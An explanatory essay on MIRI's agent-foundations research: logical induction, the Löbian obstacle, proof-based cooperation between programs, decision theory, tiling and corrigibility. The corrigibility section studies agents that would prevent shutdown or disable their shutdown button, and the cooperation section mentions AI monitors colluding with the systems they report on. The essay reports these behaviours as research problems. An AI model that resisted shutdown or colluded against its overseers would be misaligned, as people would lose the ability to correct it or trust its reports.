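Logical induction is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave a single condition for such probabilities, proved that a computer program can meet it, and derived many other good properties from it. The program is far too slow for practical use, but logical induction is MIRI's best-known technical result and the clearest case of the institute's theorists answering a question they had set themselves.

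### The trouble with knowing every consequence

Someone who hasn't looked up the 87,653rd digit of π should probably give about a 10 percent chance to the claim that it is a 7, but standard probability theory doesn't allow that. Under the theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, the claim follows from any truth, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner must be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is something else, the claim must have a probability of zero.

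Thinking can reduce uncertainty about the digit of π, but not about how a hidden coin landed. Bayes' rule covers how to change beliefs after seeing the coin, but not how to change them while thinking about the digit. For example, when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and his co-authors felt tempted to put more faith in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but they had no rule for how much more.

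The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950. In 1964 Haim Gaifman defined what it would mean for probabilities over logical sentences to be coherent, or fully consistent with logic, but only a reasoner with unlimited time could have such probabilities. Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that the law about implication should apply only after someone has proved the implication. That left open what to believe in the meantime. Demski (2012) found a computable method whose probabilities become coherent if it runs forever, though they need not be reasonable along the way. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a more attractive set of probabilities in 2013, and Will Sawin and Demski then showed that no computer can even approximate it.

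Another line of work began with Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who defended the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a standard for a reasoner with limited time, since a bookmaker can win by knowing one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Hacking and later Ellery Eells wanted a weaker standard. Aaronson argued in 2013 that any solution would have to take account of how much computation problems require. Garrabrant and colleagues combined these ideas by requiring only that no *fast* betting strategy can win without limit.

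### A market in mathematical statements

The definition has four parts. The first is a deductive process, a program that adds a finite number of theorems to a published list each day. On day *n*, for instance, it might list every statement that can be proved from the usual axioms of arithmetic in at most *n* characters.

A market is a program that each day gives every statement a price between $0 and $1. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75 percent.

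A trader is a program that each day produces an order to buy and sell shares. The order is a formula that can depend on all prices so far, including that day's. It has to be continuous, so a tiny change in a price can make only a tiny change in the order. The trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

The last part is a rule for when a trader has beaten the market. Garrabrant and colleagues value the trader's holdings in every "world" that is still open, meaning every way of labeling statements true or false that fits the published theorems and the ordinary rules for "and," "or" and "not." This counts shares in statements that never get a proof or a refutation, which a tally of money collected from proved theorems would miss. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of one statement at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents, for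 $5 in all. The deductive process then publishes a proof that at least one of the two is true. In every open world the shares are now worth at least $10, so the trader has gained at least $5, even if nobody can ever prove either statement separately.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains grow without limit over time. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

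### How the algorithm sets its prices

It isn't obvious that any program could meet this criterion, because there are infinitely many traders to defend against, and their orders depend on the prices the program is trying to set. The algorithm pools all the traders into one and finds prices at which the combined trader can't make money.

The algorithm first lists every efficient trader by running through every pairing of a program with a time limit, cutting off any program that exceeds its limit. The *k*th trader joins on day *k*. Some traders would run up unlimited losses, so the algorithm scales down each trader's orders so that it can't lose more than its budget of *b* dollars in any open world. Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a trader will need, so the pool includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. The copy of trader *k* with budget *b* gets the weight 2^−(*k*+*b*),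 so the third trader with a $2 budget gets a weight of 1/32.

An example with one statement and two traders shows how prices are set. Suppose that at a price of *p* dollars, one trader orders 4 × (0.60 − *p*) shares and the other orders 0.10 − *p*, where a negative order is a sale. At 50 cents, the first buys 0.4 shares and the second sells 0.4, so together they trade nothing and can't gain. If together they still wanted to buy at $1, the price would stay at $1, since nobody profits by paying a dollar for something worth at most a dollar.

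With many statements, the order for one may depend on the prices of all the others. Garrabrant and colleagues define a map that adds the pool's order for each statement to its price and cuts off the result at zero and one. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the pool buys only at $1 and sells only at zero, so it can't profit. The algorithm searches for an approximation close enough to limit the pool's gain on day *n* to 2^−*n* dollars, which adds up to less than $1 over all days.

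Traders have to be continuous so that some price always balances their orders. A statement can be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy it at every price under 50 cents and sell it at every other price, no price would balance its orders. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between.

The pool receives a fixed fraction of each trader's profits, and the weighted losses of all the other traders can't exceed $2. If any trader could profit without limit, the pool could too, but the pool never makes even $1, so no trader can. The third trader, for example, on its $2 budget, can never make more than 32 × ($1 + $2), or $96.

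### Betting on far digits of π

Now let the *n*th statement be that the digit of π at a certain position is a 7. The Ackermann function gives the position, and it grows so fast that nobody could write out the fourth position in full. A program can write down each statement quickly but cannot work out the digit by day *n*. Assume that one in ten of these digits is a 7 and that no fast method predicts them better than giving each a 10% chance of being a 7.

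Suppose the market keeps pricing these statements at 6 cents. A trader can exploit this by buying one share when the price is 8 cents or less, none at 9 cents or more, and a fraction of a share in between (half a share at 8.5 cents), so that its orders vary continuously with the price. To limit its risk, it never holds more than one share's worth of unsettled claims. It waits, possibly for an extremely long time, until the deductive process settles the digit, and then buys another underpriced claim.

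After a thousand such purchases, the trader has spent $60. About a hundred of its shares have paid $1 each, which leaves a profit of about $40. Each further thousand purchases earns about $40 more, so the profit grows without limit. If the market instead charged 15 cents, a different trader could sell a thousand shares for $150, pay out about $100 and keep about $50. In a logical inductor, neither trader's profit can grow forever. So for any margin of error, the price of the *n*th statement on day *n* eventually stays within that margin of 10 cents. Each price later moves to $0 or $1 as the digit becomes known.

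The flat price of 10 cents depends on the assumption about prediction. If someone found a fast rule for picking out digits that were twice as likely to be 7s, a trader using that rule could profit by buying at 10 cents. The market would then have to charge about 20 cents for those digits.

### What follows from one condition

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had wanted good reasoning about logic to have. They designed their algorithm to have only two, being computable and hard to exploit, and ten more turned out to follow. The companion paper *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why being hard to exploit can lead to so many other properties. If the algorithm's prices never came to reflect a pattern that a fast program can identify, a trader could make money from that pattern forever.

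Convergence is the simplest example. The price of each statement eventually settles on a single number, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could profit each time by buying at 40 and selling at 60. The final prices are also coherent. Every theorem ends at $1 and every refutable statement at zero, while statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute end somewhere in between. If two statements exclude each other, the final price of "one or the other" is the sum of their final prices.

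Demski's method was already coherent in the limit, and logical induction's new contribution was to reach good prices early. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. One can prove it for any particular input by running the program to the end, but for the hundredth input that might take until day one billion. For all large enough *n*, a logical inductor still prices "the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" near $1 by day *n*. The prices of the three separate outputs also come to add up to about $1, even while nobody knows which is right.

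Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced striking formulas, often without proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably believe new ones long before he could prove them.

Calibration means that about 80 percent of the statements priced at 80 cents turn out to be true. A logical inductor is calibrated only in a qualified sense. Suppose that truth comes in ever larger clusters, so that ten statements share one unpredictable answer, the next hundred share another and the next thousand share a third. Pricing each at 50 cents is correct, but partway through a large cluster the share of statements that have turned out true can be far from half. The theorem therefore says that if this share converges, it converges to the right value, and otherwise it keeps returning close to that value. Critch (2016), in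 slides also titled *Logical Induction*, noted that avoiding exploitation seemed to require calibration only on bets that are settled quickly enough.

Self-trust is the property most directly relevant to MIRI's agenda, because Gödel's results had been an obstacle to an agent trusting its successor. A logical inductor avoids part of this problem by using probabilities. Given that tomorrow's probability for a statement will be above 95 percent, today's probability for it is at least about 95 percent, as it should be if tomorrow's reflects more information.

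Logical induction can handle the usual paradoxes of self-reference. Take the statement "tomorrow this statement will have a probability below 80 percent." Being confident that it is true would make it false, and being confident that it is false would make it true. A logical inductor's prices for a series of such statements converge to 80 percent, so closely that no fast trader can tell whether a given price will be above or below it. The inductor also comes to expect that no search of any given computable length will find a contradiction in its own axioms of arithmetic, but it never becomes certain that those axioms are consistent.

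### What the theorem leaves out

The algorithm is far too slow to be practical. It tries one set of prices after another and checks each against every possible assignment of true and false to the statements under consideration. A hundred statements have about 10^30 such assignments. Garrabrant and colleagues call the runtime "abysmal" and say they prioritized theoretical clarity over speed.

A more basic weakness is that the criterion guarantees nothing about any particular day. If someone set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, it would still be a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days can't give a trader unlimited profits. The limits on those profits also soon become too high to be useful. The third trader's limit was $96, but the same calculation gives the hundredth trader, with a $1 budget, a limit of about 10^31 dollars.

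There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait for good prices. If a computer could calculate a day after which every theorem's price must be above, say, 99 cents, and do the same for every other margin, it could use those dates to decide whether any statement is a theorem. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no computer can decide this for every statement. A better algorithm would therefore not remove the problem, although it might do much better on the statements people care about.

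The theory also doesn't cover how to act. A person with a deadline has to decide which questions are worth thinking about, while a logical inductor just prices everything. Nor does the theory solve the 2014 agenda's problem of working out what would happen if an agent acted differently. The market's conditional probabilities, which divide the price of "A and B" by the price of B, don't help when B is an action that the agent provably won't take, because B's price goes to zero and the ratio is undefined at zero. Garrabrant and colleagues adopt the convention that the answer is then 1, whatever A is, which is no help to an agent weighing its options. They call their algorithm's ability to answer such questions "interesting but unclear."

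Part of the shortfall was unavoidable. Gaifman's condition requires a reasoner who sees more and more examples of a general law to approach certainty in it. Sawin and Demski had proved that no computable method can meet this condition while also being coherent in the limit and avoiding certainty about statements that can be neither proved nor disproved. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up Gaifman's condition and kept the other two.

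### What people did with it

The paper attracted attention outside MIRI. In *Stuff That's Happened*, Aaronson described it as a major paper that directly addressed a question his blog's readers kept raising. Open Philanthropy had considered the result before publication, in its 2016 review. Follow-up work began quickly. MIRI (2016) listed four new research posts on logical inductors in its October newsletter, including one on inductors that trust their own limiting beliefs. Critch planned to improve the theory and use it to ask new questions about alignment.

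Garrabrant and colleagues also hoped logical inductors would be useful for studying bounded rationality, which concerns how agents should reason and choose with limited time and computing power. Models in economics and game theory often assume reasoners who know every consequence of their beliefs, and the paper proposed replacing these reasoners with logical inductors. This would make the models more realistic in principle, but logical inductors offer no guarantees at any given time.

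*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty and restates the algorithm as a prediction market. It addresses how to bet on claims that may never be settled. A market that paid out only on proved statements would be pricing whether a proof exists, so an unprovable statement and its negation could both be worth nothing. Valuing shares across all open worlds avoids this, because one of the two is true in each world, so their prices should add up to $1.

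*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies a related but more practical approach to language models that predict real events. Suppose a model gives a 70 percent chance that a bill will pass and a 40 percent chance that it won't. A bettor could sell a $1 share in each outcome for $1.10 in total, pay out exactly $1, and keep 10 cents whatever happened. The paper's ArbitrageForecaster adjusts an ordinary forecaster's answers to remove such opportunities. It can apply several checks in turn, with weights to stop the later ones from counting too much.

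ArbitrageForecaster uses the same basic idea as logical induction, that a set of beliefs is faulty if a bettor can profit from it without knowing the answer. But it enforces only a short list of chosen rules, whereas a logical inductor can't be exploited by any betting strategy that can be computed quickly. The resemblance is also weak evidence of MIRI's influence, because betting arguments of this kind go back to Ramsey and de Finetti. Theorists were still using the idea eight years after the logical induction paper, but these applications are modest, and how much the idea helps with alignment is still disputed.

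### How a few people found it

Garrabrant began thinking about how to combine different probabilities for the same event in June 2013, before he had any connection with MIRI. That December he described a proposal to Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at his local LessWrong meetup. Demski happened to be almost the only other person working on the same problem. In April 2014 they started a MIRIx group to study it, but soon gave up on the proposal. Under their method, learning that A implies B could sharply lower the probability of B, which should never happen.

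In August 2014 the two visited MIRI and discussed the problem with Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Christiano. Soon afterward Garrabrant proposed a more exact target, which he called the Benford test. In many fast-growing sequences, about 30 percent of the numbers start with 1. He wanted an algorithm that would assign that probability to a leading 1 in numbers far too large to compute. His group failed repeatedly for about six months. In March 2015 he found an algorithm that passed, though he considered it ugly, and he became a MIRI contractor to write it up.

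Garrabrant then had one algorithm that passed the Benford test and another, based on Demski's earlier work, that became coherent in the limit. He spent most of the next year trying to get both properties at once. Fallenstein contributed a partial result, and Jessica Taylor, another MIRI researcher, had proved a lemma Garrabrant needed for a stronger version of the test. He joined the staff full time in December 2015.

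In February 2016, while walking to work, he realized that both properties were special cases of a single condition on a market, that no gambler with finite starting wealth could make unlimited profits from it. Taylor pointed out that suitable prices could be found if the gamblers' trades varied continuously with prices, and the two of them had the core of the proof the same day. The group spent another six months tidying up the theory, but nearly all the properties in the final paper already held for the first algorithm they found.

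The whole effort took a little over three years. Nobody recorded the hours, but the search probably took one or two researcher-years, and six months of work by up to five authors could have added two or three more. A total of two to five researcher-years would be 4 to 10 percent of the agent foundations program. The result also came sooner than MIRI had hoped. About a year before the paper came out, MIRI's leadership named five big open problems and said serious progress on any of them within five years would be thrilling. MIRI counted logical induction as serious progress on two of them, and perhaps on a third.

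This is evidence against a sweeping version of the ability explanation. People had known about the problem for more than sixty years, and able philosophers and computer scientists had worked on it, before a small group found a definition in a few years that unified much of the subject. So many properties followed from one definition that it also suggests they had found a good concept, which is what deconfusion was supposed to produce. Someone who thinks MIRI's researchers weren't able enough to solve alignment can still argue that logical uncertainty was an easier problem, but not that they were incapable of original foundational work.

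The group also had advantages that much of the agenda lacked. They could borrow from well-developed theories of betting, prediction and computation. They had no working AI system to experiment on, but they could test proposals mathematically. A proposal either passed the Benford test or failed it, and the result about A and B was enough to rule out the first idea. This fits the feedback explanation fairly well, if exact mathematical tests count as feedback as well as experiments.

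Logical induction is a single success that only partly solved its problem, so it would be a mistake to generalize from it. Still, if each of the six topics on the 2014 agenda had needed two to five researcher-years, as logical induction did, MIRI could have made comparable progress on all of them in 12 to 30 researcher-years, fewer than the roughly 50 it used.

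## What became of the other problems on the agenda?

Nobody has fully solved any of the other five problems on the 2014 agenda. MIRI's researchers proved some surprising theorems about programs that reason about themselves and each other, but they made much less progress on corrigibility and value learning, where it was harder to say what a solution would look like.

### The Löbian obstacle

Vingean reflection is the problem of how an agent can trust a successor whose actions it can't predict. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that take an action only after proving that it meets some condition, such as being safe. One example would be software that controls a dam and opens a gate only after proving that the town downstream won't flood. This software might have to decide whether to replace itself with a faster version that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule.

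Approving the new version is harder than it looks. The new version will open a gate only if it has a proof that doing so is safe, but the old version can't just assume that anything with a proof is true. For a gate and a flood it has never examined, it has to prove, "If there is a proof that opening this gate is safe, then opening it is safe."

Löb's theorem, published by Martin Löb in 1955, rules this out in nearly every useful case. Under the theorem, if a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic proves □P → P, where □P means "P has a proof," then it also proves P. So the old version can prove "if there is a proof that the gate is safe to open, then it is safe to open" only when it can already prove that the gate is safe to open. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, means the old version would have to check all its successor's decisions in advance, which defeats the purpose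 of building a better successor.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose a system proves □P → P, and we add "not P" as an axiom. The enlarged system can prove that P has no proof in the original system, since otherwise P would be true. But if the original system can't prove P, then adding "not P" can't cause a contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. This means "not P" contradicts the original axioms, so the original system can prove P.

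One repair is to give the old version an extra axiom stating that the new version's proofs are reliable. The old version can then approve a successor that lacks this axiom, but each successor must be logically weaker than the one before. If the first version starts with ten such axioms, the eleventh has none and can't approve a twelfth.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid this decline in logical strength. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes each as an endless chain of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none drops below a fixed level of strength. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought these devices only partly addressed the underlying puzzle. Weaver suggested letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying program, this could mean restricting which parts of its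 code it may rewrite.

Too much trust in a successor can also cause failure. Suppose each version of an agent has to make sure that a button eventually gets pressed. If every version can rely on the next one, each can leave the job to its successor, and none of them ever presses the button. MIRI's researchers called this the procrastination paradox.

Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher, raised a more basic objection in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He noted that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. He thought a logical proof about the outside world was no more reliable than a statistical calculation, because the proof still rests on assumed probabilities. Stuart Armstrong, who worked with MIRI, had already pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. If the agents people build reason with probabilities, the obstacle posed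 by the theorem may matter less than it seemed to in 2013.

The Löbian obstacle that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff identified is a real difficulty for theories of agents that reason by logic, and other researchers still have to work around it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie many models in game theory and philosophy, become inconsistent when agents can make statements about their own beliefs, and offers two replacements that avoid the problem. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the obstacle as a limit on self-improving AI and settles for approximate trust over a limited period.

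### Programs that read each other's code

Löb's theorem can also help agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, it lets programs cooperate where ordinary game theory recommends betrayal, if each can read the other's source code before it moves.

In the 1980s J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and neither can be cheated. But the program, now known as CliqueBot, defects against an opponent that behaves identically and differs only by an extra space in its code.

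*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Vladimir Slepnev proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other.

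1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot will find it and cooperate, so □A → B. For the same reason, □B → A.
2. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each part separately. By step 1, both programs then cooperate. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" has a proof.

Both programs find this proof and cooperate. The argument doesn't require their code to be identical, so it also holds for FairBots written in different programming languages and for some that use different axioms.

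FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could defect against such a program without penalty. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues also wanted to say which program was best, but each natural definition of "best" had problems.

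The original FairBot may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Critch limited the search in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). His version checks every proof up to some length *k* and defects if none proves that its opponent cooperates. Critch proved that two such programs cooperate with each other once *k* is large enough, even though a proof about a long search seems to need to be longer than the search allows. How large *k* must be is still unknown, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this among the open problems he recommends to mathematicians.

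Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled a related question that Critch and two colleagues had left open in 2022. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, they worked out what happens when Critch's program, which they call DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), meets CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). Their formal system treats the names of the two moves symmetrically, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns each program into the other, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, while CupodBot cooperates and loses out.

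The exchange also shows that two CupodBots defect against each other for large *k*, although CupodBot sounds like the friendlier program. Duclaux and colleagues checked all their results in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs, and believe this is the first such check for programs with limited proof searches.

Later work treats cooperation between AI systems less favorably than MIRI's researchers did. If one system is supposed to report on another, the two may cooperate by colluding against the people who rely on the report. In experiments, programs that could learn more about each other sustained more cooperation. The work also includes a proof that cooperation breaks down completely if each player can change what its program does without the other noticing. The old theory might therefore help people work out how much AI systems should be allowed to know about each other. However,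 current AI systems don't choose their actions by searching for proofs, so the results describe an idealized case.

### Decision theories

MIRI wanted a decision theory under which an agent would cooperate with an exact copy of itself without needing a proof about the copy. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory treats a decision as the output of a computation that may be running in more than one place. He and Soares put the rule more simply in 2017 when they presented functional decision theory, under which an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best results everywhere that procedure is used. An agent that follows this rule cooperates with its own copy.

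Wei Dai, an independent researcher, developed updateless decision theory in response to Yudkowsky's early writing. An agent following the theory does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money, and under most decision theories the agent should refuse. But an agent that commits to paying before the toss gains $45 on average, so under updateless decision theory it should pay.

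In Dai's first version, an agent chose each action separately and could fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent has to choose twice between a red and a green button, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it starts out believing that it will probably choose red the other time, it chooses red now. In Dai's second version, the agent avoids this by choosing the whole plan at once.

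These theories work well on puzzles in which someone has already specified what depends on the agent's choice, but they lack a general way to work this out. The five-and-ten problem shows why this is hard. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it decides by looking for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 gets it $5 and taking the $10 gets it nothing, it takes the $5. Standard logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its first half is false, so "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true simply because the agent doesn't take the $10.

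The agent therefore makes a foolish choice based on a valid proof. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists if finding it would make its conclusion true, and the agent will make this mistake if it finds that proof first. MIRI's researchers found several ways to block particular cases, but no general account of what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently.

### Trust without proofs

In 2025, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport revived work on the tiling problem using updateless decision theory. An agent "tiles" if it doesn't want to change its own important properties, so that they repeat over time like tiles on a floor. As far as they knew, the three were the first to publish tiling theorems for this decision theory.

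Their first theorem covers Dai's second version, which chooses its whole plan at once. It assumes the world rewards agents only for what they do, not how they decide. For any plan that involves the agent rewriting itself, another plan produces the same behavior without rewriting and does just as well. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying, because an agent that decides everything in a single calculation never has to trust a later version of itself.

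The theorem for Dai's first version is more relevant, since that agent makes each choice without knowing how it will make the others. But the theorem needs a second assumption, which rules out coordination failures like the one with the buttons. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent's decisions are good, which is close to what they wanted to prove. They then replaced it with narrower assumptions, and they describe all the results as sketches.

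Other people are still working on the problem. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor, who joined MIRI's research staff in 2018, studied a simple program that accepts successors it can prove safe. The program can't prove itself safe, but a small change restores its trust in itself. Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) records an idea of Garrabrant's for improving the tiling theorems by letting different instances of an agent communicate. According to the *Abram Demski* page from MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, he is also studying when people should trust an AI, by modeling human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another.

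This is useful progress on a question MIRI first stated formally in 2013, but it hasn't produced a practical way to check a successor. Demski and colleagues say tiling theorems have a long way to go before they yield much practical advice.

### Agents, boundaries and unknown worlds

AIXI, a model of an ideal agent, considers only computable worlds, so it can't consider a world that contains another AIXI, which isn't computable. Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, remove this limitation. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle.

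A program could create a paradox by querying the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputting whichever the oracle reports as less likely. Any fixed answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering at random, giving each answer half the time. The two outputs are then equally likely, so neither answer is wrong.

Taylor and Fallenstein then worked with Jan Leike on an old problem in game theory. Players who update on what they observe of each other can learn to play well if each gives some probability to the other's actual strategy. It is hard to find a set of strategies that guarantees this, because the best reply to strategies in the set usually falls outside it. MIRI's *October 2016 Newsletter* (2016) announced their solution, which uses a set of strategies that can consult a reflective oracle. In 2025, Cole Wyeth and colleagues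 gave this approach a firmer theoretical basis. No ordinary program can fully implement a reflective oracle, so the solution is more useful to theorists than to engineers.

Garrabrant's later work returned to the question of what separates an agent from its world. His Cartesian frames, from 2020, represent a situation as a grid with a row for each thing the agent could do, a column for each thing the environment could do, and the resulting world in each cell. Take a walker who can carry an umbrella, leave it at home, or carry it only if it rains. The last option is possible only if the walker can tell whether it is raining, so the grid shows what the agent can observe as well as what it can control. The same world can have many grids, depending on what counts as the agent, and the theory has no rule for choosing among them.

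Finite factored sets, from 2021, are a way to infer the order of events from probabilities. Suppose a machine copies ones and zeros, 70 percent of the originals are ones, and it miscopies either digit 10 percent of the time. The original then gives no information about whether the copy matches it, but the copy does, because it is a 1 in 70 percent of the matching pairs and only 30 percent of the mismatched ones. Garrabrant's method uses this difference to infer that the original came first. He and five co-authors extended the theory in 2024 to describe causes at different levels of detail. It remains a theory about variables and their order, and does not yet identify agents.

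Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, and Alex Appel, a MIRI contractor, developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to be right. Suppose an agent knows that every second digit in a sequence is 0 but has no idea what produces the rest. An ordinary Bayesian has to assign probabilities to the rest. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the whole set of probability distributions that fit what it knows, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case expected result over that set. It can bet confidently on the zeros and avoid relying on the other digits. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy proved bounds on how much such an agent loses while it is learning, but the theory is far from describing an agent that could learn quickly in a world like ours.

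Other theorists have worked on the diamond problem, in which an agent has to find atoms in a new theory of physics. Wentworth and David Lorell have given conditions under which the hidden variables in one model must translate into those of another model that makes the same predictions. Levine discusses this alongside work by Sam Eisenstat, long a member of MIRI's agent foundations team, on how an agent's concepts arise from its predictions. If an AI's model met Wentworth and Lorell's conditions, its makers could in principle find their own concepts in it. Nobody has shown that this works for a concept as complicated as human welfare.

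### Corrigibility and value learning

In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong tried to design an agent that lets people use its shutdown button. An agent that expects 10 points if it keeps working and 3 if someone shuts it down has a reason to prevent the shutdown. One idea, called utility indifference, is to give the agent 7 extra points whenever someone presses the button, so that it expects 10 either way.

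An agent that is indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed has no reason to keep the button working. It would disconnect the button if that saved a little electricity, and it might build a successor that has no button. None of the proposals in the 2015 paper met all of the paper's requirements. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley made the difficulty more precise without removing it. He proved theorems suggesting that agents with fairly ordinary preferences will often try either to prevent people from pressing the button or to get them to press it.

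Value learning has a similar record. A player who loses at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Levine explains that the same behavior always fits many combinations of a goal and a model of the world, so nobody can infer both from behavior without further assumptions. Armstrong co-wrote a 2018 paper arguing that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt have proved that someone who knows an agent's goal can reconstruct its causal model of the world by watching how it copes with many changes to that world, but in value learning the goal is unknown.

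The table gives the state of each problem.

| Problem | Best result so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | Logical induction | Good probabilities by a known date |
| Trusting a successor | Tiling theorems for updateless agents (2025) | Realistic assumptions |
| Cooperation between programs | Proof that two FairBots cooperate, with computer-checked extensions (2026) | How long the search must be, and which program is best |
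| Decision theory | Updateless and functional decision theory | What would follow from an action the agent doesn't take |
| Predicting similar agents | Reflective oracles | A version that computers can run |
| Agent boundaries and time | Cartesian frames and finite factored sets | A way to identify agents |
| Worlds too complex to model | Infra-Bayesianism | Fast learning in rich environments |
| Finding familiar things in a new model | Conditions for translating between models | A method that works for complicated concepts |
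| Corrigibility | Utility indifference | A design that meets all the requirements |
| Value learning | Proofs that behavior alone is not enough | The right extra assumptions |

### What MIRI predicted

MIRI's researchers forecast how much progress they would make in each area and scored themselves afterward, both on a scale from 1 ("limited" progress) to 5 ("sizable"). Soares made the forecasts for 2015 through 2017, and MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* collects them. In the table below, each cell gives the forecast and then the score. MIRI called the last two areas "error tolerance," which includes corrigibility, and "value specification."

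| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and world-models | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 |
| Corrigibility | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| Value learning | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 |

Eight of the fifteen forecasts were exactly right, four were too low and three were too high. The forecasts and the scores both total 13 for 2015 and 15 for 2016, so Soares was good at predicting how much progress the team would make, but not which problems it would come from. The three forecasts that were too high were all in corrigibility and value learning, while Vingean reflection scored three points above its forecast two years in a row.

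Garrabrant made the forecasts for 2018, using new categories. He predicted a 3 for decision theory and scored it 2. World-models got a 1 against a forecast of 3, and robust delegation, which now included Vingean reflection, corrigibility and value learning, got a 1 against a forecast of 2. Subsystem alignment and a category for other work each got the 2 he had predicted.

The 2018 scores probably understate what the team did, because they covered only published work and MIRI kept more of its research private that year than Garrabrant had expected. Eisenstat's proof of a version of the tiling theorem for logical inductors counted toward robust delegation, but a longer tiling paper that Soares was preparing never came out. MIRI then stopped making these forecasts because it couldn't predict how much it would publish, which ended its most systematic public record of its own progress after four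 years.

MIRI graded its own work, so the scores may be generous. It based each score mainly on the importance of the year's best results. A theorem is easier to recognize as a result than a clearer understanding of a vague concept, so the scale may have favored the more mathematical areas. Even so, the scores broadly agree with the results. The team did best where it could state a question exactly enough to test an answer, as with FairBot or the Benford test, and worst where it first had to work out what it meant for an agent to accept correction or to learn what people value.

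Stating a problem precisely didn't always lead to a solution. MIRI could state the shutdown problem quite precisely but not solve it, and decision theory had plenty of exact puzzles but no general account of what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. In both cases, the team could show that a proposal failed without learning what to put in its place.

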